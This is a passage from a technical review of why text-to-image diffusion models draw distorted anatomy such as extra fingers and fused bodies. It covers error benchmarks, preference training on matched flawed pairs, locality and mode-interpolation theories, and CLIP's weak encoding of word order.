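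The ranking of the models is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues' annotators found flaws in 58.5% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's images and 37.0% of FLUX.1-dev's, the reverse of the detector's order. Their count includes flawed objects and animals, and the prompts were different, but the labels came from people rather than a detector.

### Error rates on HAF-Bench

*Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (Li, Xiu and Liu, 2026) introduces HAF-Bench, which has 100 prompts in each of five categories: basic anatomy, meaningful gestures, people touching their own bodies, people handling objects, and full bodies. Gemini 3 Pro judges whether each image contains a severe and obvious error, with instructions to ignore minor flaws and background figures and to pass an image if it is unsure.

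By this standard, 87.3% of SDXL's images and 41.7% of FLUX.1-dev's had an error. Eleven human raters found errors in more of the images, 97.5% and 45.2%, perhaps because the judge was instructed to be lenient. The judge's answers matched human judgments in 82% of cases, but this figure combines verdicts on single images with choices between two images, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the error count.

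Automatic judges are generally weak at assessing anatomy. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2026) found that anatomy is much harder for multimodal models to learn to judge than some other image qualities. In Ma and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o counted five fingers on a hand that clearly had six. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o caught only 22% of the images with abnormal human anatomy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47%.

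HAF-Bench's prompts are deliberately difficult, so its error rates are higher than those in everyday use. Li and colleagues also ran FLUX.1-dev on 1,250 descriptions of acrobatics, dance, drama, cosplay and film scenes from Human-Art, an existing collection, and found an error rate of 22.3%.

### Whether contact and unusual poses cause errors

If some requested relationships make anatomy harder to draw, errors should rise when people touch each other, handle objects or take unusual poses. HAF-Bench's categories seem well suited to testing this, but Li and colleagues use them to compare models before and after extra training, not to compare the categories with each other. Differences between categories would also be hard to interpret, because a prompt about a gesture puts a hand in the foreground while a full-body picture makes it small, and a judge that ignores minor flaws is more likely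 to accept a small hand. This may be why acrobats and dancers, who take stranger poses than most people, had a lower error rate than HAF-Bench's subjects.

MagicBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, has 100 prompts each for one person, two people and larger groups, and a trained model checks the images for anatomical errors. The expected figures for two people below aren't in the paper. They are the squares of the one-person rates, which assumes that errors in the two people are independent and that the second person is no harder to draw than the first.

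| Model | One person correct | Two people, expected | Two people, actual | Larger group correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-image-1 | 84% | 71% | 44% | 9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 80% | 64% | 43% | 16% |
| Seedream 3.0 | 93% | 86% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen-Image | 91% | 83% | 34% | 8% |
| SDXL | 69% | 48% | 21% | 8% |

Every model did much worse with two people than this arithmetic predicts. The interactions in the two-person prompts, such as working together or talking, could be responsible. But each person also takes up less of the image, and an image missing a requested person counts as an error too.

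The results for animals suggest that models have difficulty drawing many bodies at once, even when the prompt doesn't call for contact between them. GPT-image-1 drew a single animal correctly 96% of the time but groups of animals only 9% of the time, even though the group prompts mostly describe herds and migrations, often seen from far away or above. It drew groups of objects correctly 85% of the time.

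The most direct test of contact is *MPIE-Bench* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten image-editing systems reference photos of two or more people and asked for a new picture of them together, with four levels of contact from none to close. Software then fitted complete 3D bodies to each picture and scored it from 0 to 1, with lower scores if the fitted bodies left human-looking areas uncovered or had broken structures.

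Anatomy scores fell at the closest level of contact for Gemini 3 Pro Image, Seedream 5 Pro and one open system, but barely changed for several others. Averaged over all ten systems, the scores were 0.54 for handshakes, 0.56 for hugs and high-fives, 0.58 for face-to-face conversation, 0.61 for grappling and 0.63 for lifts in a dance. Grappling scored slightly higher than conversation even though it involves far more contact.

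These differences are too small to be reliable with this measure. Resizing the images to a common resolution raised the systems' anatomy scores by 0.06 to 0.14, more than the gap between most of the activities. On five questions about anatomy, checklist answers derived from the 3D bodies correlated with human ratings at only 0.24 to 0.38. So the study gives no good evidence that errors rise steadily with contact, but it can't rule that out.

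The evidence on unusual poses is mainly examples. Käs, Schönherr and Leibe (2026) show in *We Still See Broken Limbs* that errors remain frequent in pictures of a contortionist, a high jumper and difficult yoga positions, even after several attempts to fix them. They don't report how much rarer the errors are in pictures of the same people standing still.

Models may also lower their error rates by drawing easier pictures than the prompt suggests. Wang and colleagues suggest that FLUX.1-dev beat newer models on MagicBench because it tends to draw people in stable, common positions. They noticed that some models left difficult parts such as hands out of view, so they added an instruction to show the complete subject.

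### A comparison that would isolate the relationship

None of these studies keeps the people and the framing the same while changing only what the people do. Four prompts that describe the same two people doing different things would come close to that comparison.

| | Familiar roles | Reversed roles |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | A groom waiting for a bride | A bride waiting for a groom |
| Contact | A groom carrying a bride | A bride carrying a groom |

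If contact causes errors, both carrying prompts should produce more distorted bodies than both waiting prompts. If unfamiliar relationships cause them, the reversed prompts should produce more in both rows. Similar rates for all four would suggest that anatomical errors don't depend on the relationship. Carrying also requires a particular pose, so a fifth prompt could test the pose alone by describing the groom with his arms held out and nobody in them.

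Raters should count errors per visible hand or limb in figures of similar size, without seeing the prompt. A tester would need about 350 images per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of images with an error.

The raters would also have to record who carries whom. Role collapse could hide how much an unusual relationship distorts bodies, because a model that draws the groom carrying the bride for both prompts may produce flawless bodies each time. Testers would need to separately examine the images that show the requested roles.

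### Training on matched errors

Li and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors. They used FLUX with a pose skeleton to generate pictures of people, then damaged one region of each. For some pictures, they had an inpainting model redraw a hand or face with instructions to distort it. For others, they corrupted the skeleton, for example by adding a finger, and generated the picture again. Of about 25,000 pairs, annotators kept the 10,652 in which the original was sound, the copy had a clear error and little else had changed.

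The training builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one image of a pair over the other. For a good image $x_w$ and its damaged copy $x_l$, the preference gap is

$$\delta=\left[L_{\text{ref}}(x_w)-L_\theta(x_w)\right]-\left[L_{\text{ref}}(x_l)-L_\theta(x_l)\right]$$

where $L_\theta$ is the prediction error of the model in training and $L_{\text{ref}}$ that of the original model. The gap is positive if training has helped the model more on the good image than on the damaged one. Standard DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap. Li and colleagues instead minimise $(\delta-\tau)^2$, which stops the gap from growing far beyond a small target $\tau$. They also multiply prediction errors inside the target region by 11 before squaring them, so that a few fingers aren't lost among all the other pixels.

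| Training of FLUX.1-dev | Images with an error | Image quality (HPSv3, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 10.31 |
| Good images only | 39.1% | 10.32 |
| Standard DPO, ordinary ranked pairs | 41.5% | – |
| Standard DPO, matched pairs | 29.3% | 9.68 |
| Full method, matched pairs | 28.9% | 10.36 |

Nearly all of the improvement in anatomy came from the matched pairs. Training on ordinary pairs, which a reward model ranked, hardly helped. The two images in each ordinary pair came from separate runs and could differ in pose, lighting and background as well as anatomy. The changes to the DPO formula reduced errors by only another 0.4 points and mainly helped preserve image quality.

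This suggests that FLUX can draw hands correctly, and that it makes many of its errors because ordinary training barely penalizes small local mistakes. The weak result from training on good images alone fits this explanation, but FLUX had generated those images itself, so training on them may have added little.

Human raters confirmed the improvement. FLUX's error rate fell from 45.2% to 26.8%, while SDXL's fell less, from 97.5% to 85.7%. Errors fell in all five categories of HAF-Bench, so the training corrected something common to gestures, self-contact and handling objects.

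Images with better anatomy didn't always match the prompt better. The retrained models sometimes drew a realistic hand but didn't show the requested number of fingers, or used two hands for a one-handed gesture.

Käs and colleagues got a larger reduction by combining preference training with selection. They collected 10,002 human comparisons of anatomy, used them to retrain SDXL, and had a scoring model choose the best of several images for each prompt. Severe errors fell to 4.1%. The prompts and the definition of an error differ from HAF-Bench's, so the two results aren't comparable. Selection can only work if some seeds give a sound body, so many distortions are not inevitable for a given prompt.

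### Hands in the leading products of 2026

Obvious hand errors seem to have become rarer in leading products, but this is an informal observation. Nobody appears to have had people count malformed hands in images that several generations of models made from the same prompts. In July 2026, Lin and colleagues wrote that current models produce convincing pictures of single subjects "with ease", and described fused limbs and extra hands as a problem in scenes where people touch.

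Their automatic checklist shows the same pattern. A vision-language judge lists anatomical errors, including bad hands, and subtracts 0.25 from a perfect score of 1 for each. GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3 Pro Image and Seedream 5 Pro averaged 0.95 or 0.96, or about one listed error per five or six images. FLUX.1 Kontext, an open model from 2025, averaged 0.64, or at least 1.4 errors per image. The judge misses fused limbs that people notice at once, so the true rates are probably higher.

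The commercial products have a much smaller lead on the scores based on 3D bodies, where the three of them score 0.58 to 0.65 and the open ones score 0.54 to 0.63. These scores mostly reflect whole limbs and torsos, so they are a poor guide to fingers. But they suggest that in pictures of several people, the commercial products' lead in anatomy is smaller than the checklist implies.

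## Theory and small models that explain extra fingers and limbs

Small diffusion models that take no prompt also draw six-fingered hands and three-legged trousers, so misread prompts can't be the only cause of distorted bodies. These models are simple enough to analyse mathematically, and researchers can choose every training image. This work has produced two explanations. One is that the network works on small patches and has no way to keep the number of limbs correct across the whole picture. The other is that it blends neighbouring kinds of training image and produces in-between images that never occur in the data.

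### Why a perfect model would only copy

Kamb and Ganguli (2025) begin *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* with the known puzzle that a diffusion model would never produce a new image if it met its training goal perfectly.

The best possible estimate of the original behind any noisy picture is a weighted average of all the training images. Each image's weight is the probability that the noisy picture came from it. At the start of generation, the picture is pure noise and the weights are nearly equal. Each step moves the picture toward the images with the most weight, which increases their weight and makes the next step move it toward them more strongly. Soon a single training image has almost all the weight, and the process ends with a copy of it.

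A model that reached the training optimum on photographs of hands would therefore never draw a sixth finger. Real networks produce both new images and errors because they fall short of that optimum, so a theory of extra fingers has to explain how they do so.

### The equivariant local score machine

Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. This design imposes two constraints, locality and equivariance. Locality means that the update to a pixel depends only on a window around it. Equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output in the same way, so the network treats a patch the same wherever it is.

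They then derived the best denoiser that obeys both constraints and called it the equivariant local score (ELS) machine. It needs no training, because it is a formula that works directly on the training images:

$$M_t[\phi](x)=\sum_{p\in P_\Omega(D)}\frac{\alpha_t\,p(0)-\phi(x)}{\sigma_t^2}\;W_t(p\mid\phi,x)$$

$$W_t(p\mid\phi,x)=\frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\Omega_x}\mid\alpha_t p,\;\sigma_t^2 I)}{\sum_{p'\in P_\Omega(D)}\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\Omega_x}\mid\alpha_t p',\;\sigma_t^2 I)}$$

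$\phi$ is the current noisy image, $\phi(x)$ is its value at pixel $x$, and $\phi_{\Omega_x}$ is the square window of pixels around $x$. $D$ is the training set, and $P_\Omega(D)$ contains every patch of the window's size from any position in any training image. For a patch $p$, $p(0)$ is the value of its central pixel. $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the proportions of image and noise, as in training. $\mathcal{N}$ is the density of a normal distribution, and $I$ means that the noise is independent in each pixel. The weight $W_t$ is the probability that the window is a noisy version of patch $p$, and the $p'$ in its denominator runs over all the patches. The result, $M_t[\phi](x)$, is the direction and strength of the pull on the pixel.

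The ELS machine has the same form as the perfect model but compares patches instead of whole images, so distant parts of a picture can end up matching different training images.

Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A perfect model would produce one or the other. Suppose the ELS machine uses 3 × 3 windows, black is −1 and white is +1, and denoising has reached the point where $\alpha_t^2=\sigma_t^2=0.5$. If the nine values in one window add up to 1, the odds in favour of the white patch are $e^{2\alpha_t/\sigma_t^2}=e^{2.83}$, or about 17 to 1. That window will almost certainly turn white, while another a few pixels away may turn black. The finished picture is a mosaic in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window. The number of such mosaics grows exponentially with the size of the image.

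### How a third sleeve appears

Kamb and Ganguli measured the range over which surrounding pixels affected each pixel's update in trained networks. The range was wide early in denoising and shrank to less than about five pixels near the end, so they gave their formula the same shrinking window.

When the formula generates a shirt like those in FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures 28 pixels wide, wide windows first settle roughly where the torso and sleeves go. A faint grey smear might remain beside the torso. Late in denoising, the window over the smear is only five pixels wide. If the training patches that resemble it most are sleeve edges, the formula sharpens the smear into a sleeve edge. The two existing sleeves lie outside the window, so they can't affect the result. The finished shirt then has three sleeves, even though every patch of it looks like part of a real shirt. An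 extra finger could form in the same way, since the side of a sixth finger looks just like the side of a fifth.

Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise, and both produced the same three-legged trousers, three-armed tops and split shoes. They show this in matched pairs of images but do not count how many of the network's errors the formula predicted.

### How closely the theory matches trained networks

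Kamb and Ganguli compared the formula's images with those of two kinds of convolutional network on four sets of small pictures: digits, clothing, everyday objects and animals, and faces. The overall match was close. The median $r^2$, the share of variation in one image that the other accounts for, ranged from 0.89 to 0.96. For one network trained on faces, the best match came from a version of the formula that takes each patch only from the same position in the training images. Position is informative there because eyes and mouths appear in similar places throughout the collection.

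But a high $r^2$ doesn't show that the theory explains the number of limbs. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan et al., 2025) compares several such formulas with a trained network. A Wiener filter, the best denoiser that computes each output pixel as a fixed weighted sum of input pixels plus a constant, matched the network better than all the recent formulas that modify the perfect denoiser. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (Levine and Weiss, 2026) proves that a linear denoiser like this keeps from its training data only the average image and how pairs of pixels vary together. It can't enforce a rule such as "exactly two sleeves". A method can therefore match a network's pixels well without explaining how many limbs the network draws, and the shared three-legged trousers are better evidence for the locality theory than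 the $r^2$ values.

Lukoianov and colleagues also dispute where locality comes from. They attribute it mainly to the training images, in which nearby pixels tend to be correlated and are therefore the most useful for removing noise. When they edited the training pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice, the trained network's updates depended on distant pixels in whatever pattern the researchers had chosen, so the data can evidently determine which pixels a network uses. Their account doesn't replace the patch formula, though, since their best predictions came from combining the two.

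Levine and Weiss argue that the training data and the window size are not enough to explain what a network generates. They trained variants of one convolutional network on the same 1,000 faces. Pooling layers shrink the image, so each pixel's update can depend on a wider window of it. With four pooling layers, the network mostly copied training faces. With three, it generated new and fairly realistic faces, and with two, badly distorted ones. That fits the locality theory. But a version with fewer channels, and so less capacity, generated blurred faces even though its window was as wide as in the version with three pooling layers.

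### Samples from an empty gap

The second explanation, which doesn't involve patches, is that diffusion models can generate samples that lie between clusters of training data. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 50,000 single numbers drawn from three narrow clusters centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The value 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre, so it practically never occurs in the training data. Yet some of the 100 million numbers the model generated fell in the gaps between clusters.

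The cause lies in the score, the quantity that determines which way and how hard each step pushes a sample. Between 1 and 2, with almost no noise left, the true score is approximately

$$s(x)=\frac{m(x)-x}{0.05^2},\qquad m(x)=1+\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-1.5)/0.05^2}}$$

where $m(x)$ is the average of the two centres, weighted by how likely $x$ is to belong to each. The score is about −189 at 1.49, a strong push down toward 1, and about +189 at 1.51, a strong push up toward 2. Aithal and colleagues found that the network learned a much smoother curve. Around 1.5 its push is too weak, and a sample that arrives there may still be in the gap when denoising ends. They call this mode interpolation, because the clusters are the modes (peaks) of the data.

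When they ran the sampler with the true score instead of the learned one, no samples landed in the gaps, so the learned score caused the errors in this example. The errors became rarer with more training data, more denoising steps and a wider gap between clusters. In a second experiment with 25 clusters on a square grid, samples appeared between nearest neighbours but not along the diagonals.

Results on images are harder to interpret. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on images with three columns, for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Each shape appeared in half the images, never more than once per image. About 5% of the generated images contained a repeated shape, such as one square at the top of its column and another at the bottom. Averaging two training images pixel by pixel would give two faint grey squares, but the model drew two solid ones. Aithal and colleagues therefore propose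 that the model blends images in its internal representation. They support this with a two-dimensional t-SNE map of one layer, where the images with two squares lie between those with a high square and those with a low one. This is weak evidence, because t-SNE doesn't preserve distances reliably. The locality theory offers a simpler explanation, that the model draws each square using a window too small to include the other.

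In their last test, they trained the model on 5,000 photographs of hands on a plain white background. It still drew hands with missing fingers and hands with six to eight. The hands in these photographs were not small or partly hidden, so extra fingers can arise without those two problems, which people often blame for such errors in models trained on web photographs.

To produce a sixth finger by interpolation, the model would have to blend two poses and draw one finger in both positions. The extra finger can't be a midpoint between two finger counts, because the model has no real seven-fingered hands to blend with five-fingered ones. Aithal and colleagues don't trace any faulty hand to a pair of poses, so the hands don't show that interpolation is the cause.

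They did find a way to detect many of the errors. At each step, one can predict the finished image by removing all the remaining noise at once. This prediction keeps changing for faulty images during steps when it is stable for sound ones. Filtering out the images whose predictions changed most removed 80% of the faulty hands and kept 81% of the sound ones. Among the 40 faulty and 88 sound hands that Aithal and colleagues labelled, this would cut the faulty share from 31% to about 10%.

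### Counting shapes, mugs and fingers

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured such errors more systematically in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*. (This is a different group from the Fu and colleagues who tested reversed roles in DALL-E 3.) Fu, Zhou and colleagues built three training sets with strict rules about how many objects or fingers an image can show. Two of the sets have 30,000 images each, one of simple shapes and the other of a computer-rendered mug, apple and clock on a table. No image in either set contains two objects of the same kind. The third set has 5,050 photographs of hands with exactly five fingers.

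Trained detectors counted the objects in the generated images. For hands, another detector first set aside images too distorted or blurred to count. On 500 images that three people had checked, this detector was over 96% accurate and the finger counter was over 99% accurate.

The table shows the percentage of images that failed. The first two samplers follow a fixed path from the starting noise, and the second calculates each step more accurately. The third adds fresh noise at every step. The last column, which isn't in the paper, divides the wrong finger counts by the number of hands clear enough to count.

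| Sampler and number of steps | Shapes | Objects | Hands, wrong count | Hands, too distorted to count | Wrong count among countable hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, 25 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 15.8 |
| First-order, 50 | 2.8 | 9.3 | 13.9 | 12.5 | 15.8 |
| First-order, 100 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 14.6 | 10.6 | 16.3 |
| Second-order, 25 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 14.5 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| Second-order, 50 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 7.2 | 17.2 |
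| Second-order, 100 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 15.4 | 8.9 | 16.9 |
| Fresh noise, 1,000 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 11.0 |

More sampling steps reduced counting errors for shapes and, slightly, for objects. For hands, Fu, Zhou and colleagues report that going from 25 to 100 steps made counting errors more common, and suggest that the extra steps may amplify local inconsistencies. But most of the rise occurs because fewer hands are too distorted to count, so more of them can be recorded as errors. Among countable hands, the first-order sampler's error rate barely changes.

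The sampler with 1,000 steps did better on everything, but it differs from the others in both the number of steps and the fresh noise. Running it with 100 steps, or the others with 1,000, would separate the two effects.

Standard quality scores are a poor guide to these errors. The most common one, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better. Across sampler settings, FID correlated strongly (above 0.88) with the share of hands too distorted to count. Its correlation with wrong counts was positive for the rendered objects but negative for hands, so settings with better FID tended to produce more wrong finger counts. A clear photograph of a six-fingered hand has nearly the same texture, colour and lighting as one of a real hand.

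Fu, Zhou and colleagues also proposed a remedy, a "joint-diffusion" model that generates the photograph together with a mask outlining the hand. They reasoned that a plain outline is easier to get right than a detailed photograph, and that learning both together would pass the correct structure on to the photograph. With the second-order sampler at 50 steps, wrong counts fell from 16.0% to 9.7%, and hands too distorted to count fell from 7.2% to 4.6%. FID got worse, rising from 23.4 to 32.1. The joint model was trained for 120,000 steps and the original for 80,000, so longer training may explain part of the gain.

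The remedy worked less well on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a large model that Fu, Zhou and colleagues first trained further on the hand images. At 25 steps with the first-order sampler, the remedy reduced wrong counts from 33.6% to 28.4% but increased hands too distorted to count from 0.6% to 9.5%, so more images failed overall. At 100 steps, it increased wrong counts from 36.3% to 41.5%. This wasn't a full test of the idea, because they had frozen most of the network, as the hand set was too small to retrain it safely.

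### Where the two explanations differ

Each explanation covers a case that the other can't. Locality can't explain the samples at 1.5, because a single number has no neighbouring pixels, and the black-and-white mosaics can't be blends of the two training images, because they contain no grey. Real networks could have both faults, but the two explanations suggest different ways to reduce errors.

| Change | If locality is the cause | If mode interpolation is the cause |
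|---|---|---|
| More denoising steps | Little effect once the steps are small | Fewer errors |
| More training images of the same kind | Little effect if the late window stays small | Fewer errors |
| A wider window late in denoising | Fewer errors | No direct effect |
| Training poses that differ more clearly | No direct effect | Fewer errors |

On the first line, the finger counts fit locality better, since 100 steps were no better than 25, but the shapes and objects fit interpolation better. On the third line, Levine and Weiss's distorted faces support locality, although widening the window further led to copying. The second and fourth lines seem to be untested on hands. Training the same network on 1,000, 5,000 and 50,000 photographs of five-fingered hands would be an easy way to start.

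Researchers also disagree about when the errors arise. Kamb and Ganguli blame the small windows near the end of denoising. Oorloff, Yacoob and Shrivastava (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Adaptive Attention Modulation*, blame the early steps, when the picture consists of vague blobs. They suspect that self-attention, the mechanism by which each region of an image draws on the other regions, sometimes strengthens a blob that should fade, and that the blob then becomes an extra finger.

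Their method divides the attention scores by an added temperature, $\tau$, before the softmax function turns them into weights. A small $\tau$ concentrates each region's attention on a few others, and a large one spreads it out. No fixed value worked for every image, so the method adjusts $\tau$ during roughly the first 40% of denoising to lower the score of a detector that flags features unlike those of the training images. It also replaces suspicious areas with fresh noise. The share of faulty images fell from 22.1% to 9.2% for hands and from 7.8% to 1.1% for shapes.

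This shows that intervening early can prevent many errors, but not that attention caused them, because the detector supplies information about real hands that the original model didn't use. The result is also compatible with late locality. If later windows sharpen an early blob into an extra finger, removing the blob prevents the finger, whichever stage causes the error.

### From small networks to large ones

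Kamb and Ganguli's theory covers convolutional networks that have no attention layers and work directly on the pixels of images up to 32 pixels wide. Large text-to-image models usually work on compressed latents, and their attention layers connect every region of the image to every other. In principle, the number of fingers already drawn could therefore affect whether such a model adds another.

Self-attention seems to reduce some of this incoherence. Kamb and Ganguli applied their formula unchanged to a network with self-attention, trained on small pictures of objects and animals. The median $r^2$ between the formula's predictions and the network's output over 100 images was 0.77, lower than for purely convolutional networks but well above the 0.48 for the perfect, copying model. Where the formula predicted a patchwork, the network most often produced a recognisable object on a smoother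 background, though some images were as incoherent as predicted. Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models*, extended the theory to a convolutional network with one self-attention layer at the end. Their analysis suggests that this layer arranges local features consistently across the whole image, and they confirmed this on a dataset designed for the purpose.

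But a network that can use the whole image doesn't necessarily do so. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024) compared transformers trained on 10, 1,000 and 100,000 images, and found that attention concentrated more on nearby regions as the number of training images increased. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) found that three different architectures differed from the perfect denoiser in the same way, mostly at intermediate noise levels. These results favour Lukoianov and colleagues' view that locality doesn't depend on convolution.

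Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly, in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*. They trained networks on pictures of four handwritten digits in which the top two had the same sum as the bottom two, such as 2 and 9 above 7 and 4. For the region $R$ that contains one digit, they measured how far the network's output there depended on that region alone:

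$$\text{LDR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in R}\left(\partial s_i/\partial x_j\right)^2}{\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j}\left(\partial s_i/\partial x_j\right)^2}\right]$$

The derivative $\partial s_i/\partial x_j$ measures how much a small change in input pixel $j$ alters the output at pixel $i$. The numerator sums over only the input pixels in $R$, and the denominator sums over all of them. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over noisy images. If every input pixel mattered equally, this "local dependency ratio" would be 0.25, because each digit fills a quarter of the picture.

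For a convolutional network with attention, the ratio stayed above 0.75 throughout training, and only 20.6% of its images obeyed the rule. Random digits would obey it 6.7% of the time, since 670 of the 10,000 possible combinations are valid. A diffusion transformer's ratio also started high, but it fell between 30,000 and 50,000 training steps. The share of valid images rose to about 90%, but almost all of them used combinations from the training set. For both networks, fewer than 0.5% of images showed a valid combination that was missing from training. The transformer had learned to use information from across the picture, but it used this to memorise combinations rather than apply the rule to new ones.

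Lu and colleagues attribute the bias to data in which any two symbols are nearly independent, so knowing one barely helps to predict another. This describes another of their tests, in which rows of brackets had to contain an even number of each kind. A network with attention followed that rule only by chance when the rows had 16 brackets. But the digits depend on each other. If one top digit is 9 and one bottom digit is 0, only one valid combination remains, compared with ten if both are 9. The convolutional network remained local even though distant digits carried useful information, which makes the digit result more relevant to hands, where the position of one finger helps a lot in predicting the others.

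Among these comparisons, only the one by Fu, Zhou and colleagues includes a large text-to-image model as it was released. They generated 5,050 hands with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from ten prompts such as "A single human hand, front view". Because they couldn't inspect its training data, they counted only hands with six or more fingers as errors. Changing the sampler and the number of steps affected this model much as it had affected their small one. This suggests that the finger problem behaves similarly in both models, but it doesn't identify the cause, since either explanation could apply to both.

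Architecture may not be the main limit in large models. Li and colleagues made anatomical errors rarer in FLUX.1-dev by training it on matched pairs, without giving it a wider view. Lu and colleagues also attribute the errors to training. Measuring the local dependency ratio around the hands before and after such training would test whether locality causes the errors. If it does, the ratio should fall as the errors become rarer.

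The newest theory still concerns small networks. In *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, Neogi and Iqbal (2026) use methods from physics to predict how quickly distant pixels come to depend on each other during denoising. They tested the predictions on convolutional models of a simple grid and of handwritten digits. As of early December 2026, no published theory appears to predict individual images from a large text-to-image model. Neither explanation covers autoregressive systems such as GPT-4o's image generator, because both depend on the score of a diffusion model.

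Neither explanation includes a prompt, so neither can explain why a model draws a cat chasing a mouse when asked for a mouse chasing a cat. They may better explain fused bodies. Where a mouse touches a cat, a small window contains fur from both animals and little sign of where one ends, so late denoising could continue the cat's back into the mouse. If so, fusion should be more common when the animals touch than when they are apart, whichever one is chasing.

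## What probes and repairs reveal about the causes

When a user asks for a mouse chasing a cat and the model draws a cat chasing a mouse, the error could have arisen at several points. The text encoder may turn both descriptions into nearly the same vectors, attention may connect the words to the wrong regions of the image, or the image network may receive the right information and still draw the more familiar scene.

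Researchers use probes and repairs to find out why these models fail. With a probe, they read out what one part of a model contains, or disable that part to see what breaks. With a repair, they change something and measure whether the images improve. Repairs are weaker evidence about causes, because they can improve the images without removing the original fault.

### Word order in CLIP

CLIP, the text encoder of the early Stable Diffusion models, learned by matching images with their captions. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it distinguishes captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Models had to choose which of two such captions matched an image, in 23,937 cases covering 48 relations. CLIP averaged 56% accuracy on spatial relations and 61% on verbs, where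 guessing would give 50%. BLIP, a similar model, gave "the grass is eating the horse" an 81% probability for a picture of a horse eating grass.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues attributed the problem to how these models are trained. When they shuffled the words of every caption, most models still found the right image almost as often. In an ordinary collection of photographs, the words "horse", "grass" and "eating" identify the picture in any order, because no other picture shows grass eating a horse. Training therefore does little to make CLIP encode who does what. The researchers suggested that this could explain why DALL-E 2 did so badly in Conwell and Ullman's tests.

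The test is limited as evidence about image generators because it uses both CLIP's image encoder and its text encoder, while a generator uses only the text encoder. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) argues that the problem arises when CLIP compares text with images, not within either encoder.

### Rebuilding a prompt from one vector

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, tested CLIP's text encoder alone, which can summarise a whole caption in a single vector. They trained a language model, T5-large, to reconstruct captions from that vector, using captions from a collection of about three million web images. They then tested it on new prompts with randomly paired nouns, such as "a crab lifting a rhino", which the language model could not guess from experience.

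The table shows the percentage of prompts that came back word for word. Each column stands for several hundred prompts of the same form.

| Encoder | "a cat and a dog" | "a cat chasing a dog" | "a cat to the left of a dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 13.4 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 48.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| negCLIP, trained on captions with swapped words | 52.8 | 39.4 | 36.2 |
| SBERT, trained on text only | 56.0 | 48.8 | 44.8 |

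Exact matching is a harsh test, since it counts "three of shrimp" as a failure for "three shrimps". The first column helps to correct for this because its prompts are plain lists like "a cat and a dog", where word order hardly matters. The larger CLIP model rebuilt "chasing" prompts about three-quarters as often as these lists, but "left of" prompts only about a third as often. So CLIP's vector loses a lot of spatial information and a smaller amount about who chases whom. The scores don't show how many failures swapped the two nouns, but some did. For example, SBERT's vector for "a dentist after examining an ape" was decoded as the ape examining the dentist.

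Kamath, Hessel and Chang also trained an encoder to preserve the sentence, and T5-large rebuilt 92.9% of the prompts from that encoder's vectors. A single vector can therefore hold these relationships, and CLIP loses them because its training doesn't require it to keep them.

In a further test with 600 pairs of images, models did badly on any property that the probe could not recover from their text vectors, and sometimes failed even when the probe could recover the property. The finding applies most directly to DALL-E 2, which Kamath, Hessel and Chang list among the models with a single-vector encoder. Stable Diffusion's image network uses a separate vector for every token, which may preserve more information from the prompt.

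### What newer models take from the encoder

Designers have since moved to much larger encoders trained on text. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) compares a CLIP text encoder of 354 million parameters with language models of 7 to 9 billion. If the encoder were still the bottleneck, a poorer encoding should make the images worse.

*Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* deliberately removes context from the prompt's encoding. For "mouse", the second word of "a mouse chasing a cat", the researchers collected unrelated sentences with "mouse" in second place, ran them through the encoder and averaged the vectors for "mouse". The average keeps the word's meaning and position but loses the information about the cat and the chase. They replaced every word's vector this way and gave the result to Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1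 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein-4B, without retraining the models.

A vision-language judge rated the images about as good as those from the normal vectors, even for prompts about positions, numbers and colours. The images for complex prompts got worse when the averages also included sentences where the word appeared in different positions. The paper concludes that the image network infers the grammar itself from the meaning and order of the words.

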